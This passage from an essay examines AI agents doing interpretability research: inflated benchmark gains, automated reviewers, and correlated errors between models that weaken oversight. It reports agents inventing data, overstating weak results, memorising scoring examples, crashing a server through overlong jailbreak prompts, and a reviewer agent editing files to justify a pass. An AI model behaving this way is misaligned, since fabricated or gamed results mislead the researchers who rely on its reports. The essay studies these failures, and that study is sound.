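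Luck alone probably can't explain the SAE experiment's rise from 0.88 to 0.97, though the researcher behind it agreed that much of the gain might be noise. Training one SAE takes about 20 minutes, so a single GPU could do roughly 100 runs in a day and a half. For the best of 100 equally good designs to look 0.09 better than average, scores would have to vary by about 0.036 from run to run, which is a lot for a measure based on thousands of features. Another researcher, Bart Bussmann, had also set Claude agents to work on the same benchmark, and they reached 0.989 with a different method.

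A more serious worry is that the improvements may work only on this artificial model. Testing on more data from the same model wouldn't reveal that. The researcher has tried the changes on real language models, but the results were inconclusive. The method from the 2010 paper failed at its original setting, and at gentler settings its effect was too small to distinguish from noise. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Claude can improve a clear score, but weak evidence that it has found a better way to study language models.

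*The Little Scientist* (2026) shows how a search can make results worse in this way. Agents wrote programs to find patterns in DNA, and a small test stood in for a larger benchmark. In one pool of programs, each written in a single attempt, choosing the program with the highest score on the small test led to lower scores on the full benchmark as the number of candidates grew. A larger set of candidates was more likely to include a program that did well only on the small test.

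The SAE researcher argued that automated work is worthwhile even if 90% of it is noise, as long as the rest contains real insights. That depends on how much it costs to find them. Properly testing one design change on language models can cost more than $1,000. If one change in ten is a real improvement, finding each improvement costs about $10,000 in testing, regardless of how little it cost to have Claude propose it.

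### Optimistic agents

Goodfire had been using research agents for several months when it published *You and Your Research Agent* (2025). The agents were useful partly because they had some knowledge of almost every subject. For example, a machine-learning specialist might not see why a model of DNA behaves differently after the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA, but an agent immediately identifies them as the signals that end a protein.

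The agents were also biased towards positive results. One that couldn't download a dataset might invent data showing the expected trend. Others described poor scores as a "meaningful signal", or wrote up the one input in 100 that gave a positive result. They also mistook results caused by bugs for breakthroughs, accepting 100% accuracy without checking whether something had gone wrong.

Goodfire attributes part of the problem to the lack of anything like a software test. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) makes the same comparison. When an agent fixes a bug in a standard coding benchmark, its fix has to pass a test that people wrote beforehand and that the agent can't edit. Research claims usually have no such test.

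Automated systems can take shortcuts even when a numerical test scores their work. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one of two agents working on recordings of Quran recitation memorised the examples used to score it. The agent stopped doing this after the researchers added a paragraph saying they would also use held-out data. In Kramár and colleagues' search for prompts that get around a model's safeguards, AlphaEvolve sometimes wrote prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the scoring counted a missing reply as a success.

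Goodfire expected many of these habits to fade as models improved, but they haven't disappeared. In Tan and colleagues' September 2026 test, Claude Opus 5 submitted a Portuguese feature despite evidence against it from the model's own control.

### Checking research by running it

Goodfire has a second agent review the first one's work, either afterwards or while the experiment is running. Chenhao Tan's group built a more formal reviewer, MechEvalAgent. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe how it examines a project's plan, code, data and report:

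- Coherence: does the code follow the plan, and do the results support the conclusions?
- Reproducibility: does the code run, and does a fresh agent get the same results without seeing the report?
- Generalisability: does the finding hold for at least one new model and one new example, and does any new method work on a similar task?

The team applied it to 30 interpretability projects. In ten, an agent tried to reproduce a known result. In another ten, an agent explored an open question, such as how a model detects sarcasm. People wrote the other ten. Of all 30 projects, over 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check.

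These figures overstate the problems, because MechEvalAgent assessed each project three times and counted a check as failed if it failed even once. A project could also lose marks for duplicated code. On average, agents' projects passed about 75% of the checks and people's projects passed 79%, so sloppy work is not unique to agents. The largest difference was in statistics. None of the 20 agent projects adequately reported the uncertainty of its main results, while 60% of the human projects did.

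Some of the errors were serious. One agent had to find the indirect object identification circuit, and concluded that its result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Its circuit kept −4.2% of the original logit difference, so on average it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one. The published circuit kept 87%. The agent may have relied on its memory of the published finding. In another project, ablating the supposed circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components.

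MechEvalAgent agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of the checks when it could run the code, but versions that could only read the project agreed on about 45%. In one project, an agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 after using only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent used the whole dataset, as the written plan specified, and got 0.72. It usually took under half an hour to review an agent's project and about an hour to review a human's project, while human reviewers averaged 2.2 hours.

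Human reviewers found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others, or 118 in all. Ecologists estimate animal populations from overlaps like this. If the humans and MechEvalAgent had worked independently and every problem had been equally easy to spot, there would have been about 118 × 87 / 67 = 153 problems, including about 15 that neither found. The true number is probably higher, because both notice obvious problems and tend to miss subtle ones.

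Early versions of MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, and later ones still tended to interpret unclear rules generously. Its test of generalisability is also lenient, because the agent gets up to three tries to find a suitable new model or example. If one success is enough, a finding that holds in only half of all models will pass 87.5% of the time.

Bai and colleagues' comparison with human reviewers was small. Three of the authors served as reviewers, and only one person assessed each project. Chenhao Tan admitted in the talk that nobody yet knew how to evaluate an agent like this. One option would be to plant known errors in sound projects and count how many the agent catches.

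### Shared blind spots

Mechanist's agents relied on Claude, except for a review by GPT-5.4. Wang, Fang and colleagues also used Claude Opus 5, alongside human experts, to judge how well the system reproduced published experiments. MechEvalAgent runs entirely on Claude Code. If a model misses an alternative explanation when it designs an experiment, a copy of that model may also miss it during the review.

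Checking a model's work with another company's model can catch some errors. Goodfire gives an example in which GPT-5 spotted an error in Claude's code. But different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

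Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two reviewers will both accept a false claim:

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each reviewer accepts a false claim, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The team tested 15 open models on true and false statements, using probes to read each model's judgement from its activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly.

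The formula shows why. Suppose each of two reviewers accepts 20% of false claims:

| Second reviewer | Correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|
| Same family, accepts 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family, accepts 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family, accepts only 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

Choosing a more accurate reviewer helps more here than choosing a more different one. Adding reviewers also helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models, acting as judges, provided only about as much independent information as two.

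The correlations could be higher or lower for reviewing research than for judging short statements. An experiment can also catch an error that every reviewer shares. Even if all the models believe that a circuit works, running it can still produce −4.2%. Experiments protect against false beliefs about results, but not against a missing control. The "belief heads" study could reproduce in every model, and the heads could still be mislabeled if nobody thought to ask what James's map shows.

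Agreement between parallel agents has the same limit. Goodfire counts several agents reaching the same conclusion as replication. This is good evidence that the result wasn't a fluke of one run, but copies of one model may share the assumption that produced the result.

### Who chooses the questions?

People chose the goal in all of these projects. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. People decided which failures counted, how to measure progress and which methods to forbid. They also kept some evaluations hidden from Claude, so a method had to work on tests it wasn't designed for.

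Kramár and colleagues recommend automated search for safety problems where one or a few numbers can measure progress. Progress on many important interpretability questions can't be measured this way, and easy automation could draw researchers towards the questions where it can. Agents would probably have improved the reconstruction score that Google DeepMind's team once used for SAEs much faster than people did, but the team would have been no closer to knowing whether the score mattered.

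Agents may also explore less widely than you would expect from their number. In the SAE experiment, Claude kept building on the first ideas that worked and tried very different ones only after some prompting. Researchers can counter this by hiding earlier results from some agents, or by selecting components and models at random. But they can't use a random sample of neurons to determine which behaviours are worth explaining.

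### What automation makes cheap

Agents can easily meet several requirements of a mature science. They can repeat a patching experiment with other prompts, compare a probe's results with those from a hundred random networks, report the uncertainty, and check that the code matches the report. People often don't remember how many things they tried, but agents can log every attempt so that others can correct for the number of tests.

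Automation also allows a control that would be impractical with human researchers. Bertran and colleagues point out that a fresh agent has no information about earlier runs beyond what is in its prompt. Someone could therefore give an agent 100 networks with random weights, without saying so, and count how often it reports a mechanism that training is supposed to have produced. If it does so for 30, its reports about trained networks deserve much less trust. A capable agent might detect that the weights are random, so researchers would also need subtler cases, such as trained networks with the mechanism removed.

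Other requirements, such as training networks from new random seeds or testing an SAE design on real language models, still take a lot of compute even if an agent does the work. People also have limited time to read the results.

Automation doesn't settle what a score should measure, whether a test resembles the situations people care about, or when an explanation is good enough to rely on. Agents can suggest answers, but more experiments of the same kind won't show whether those answers are right.
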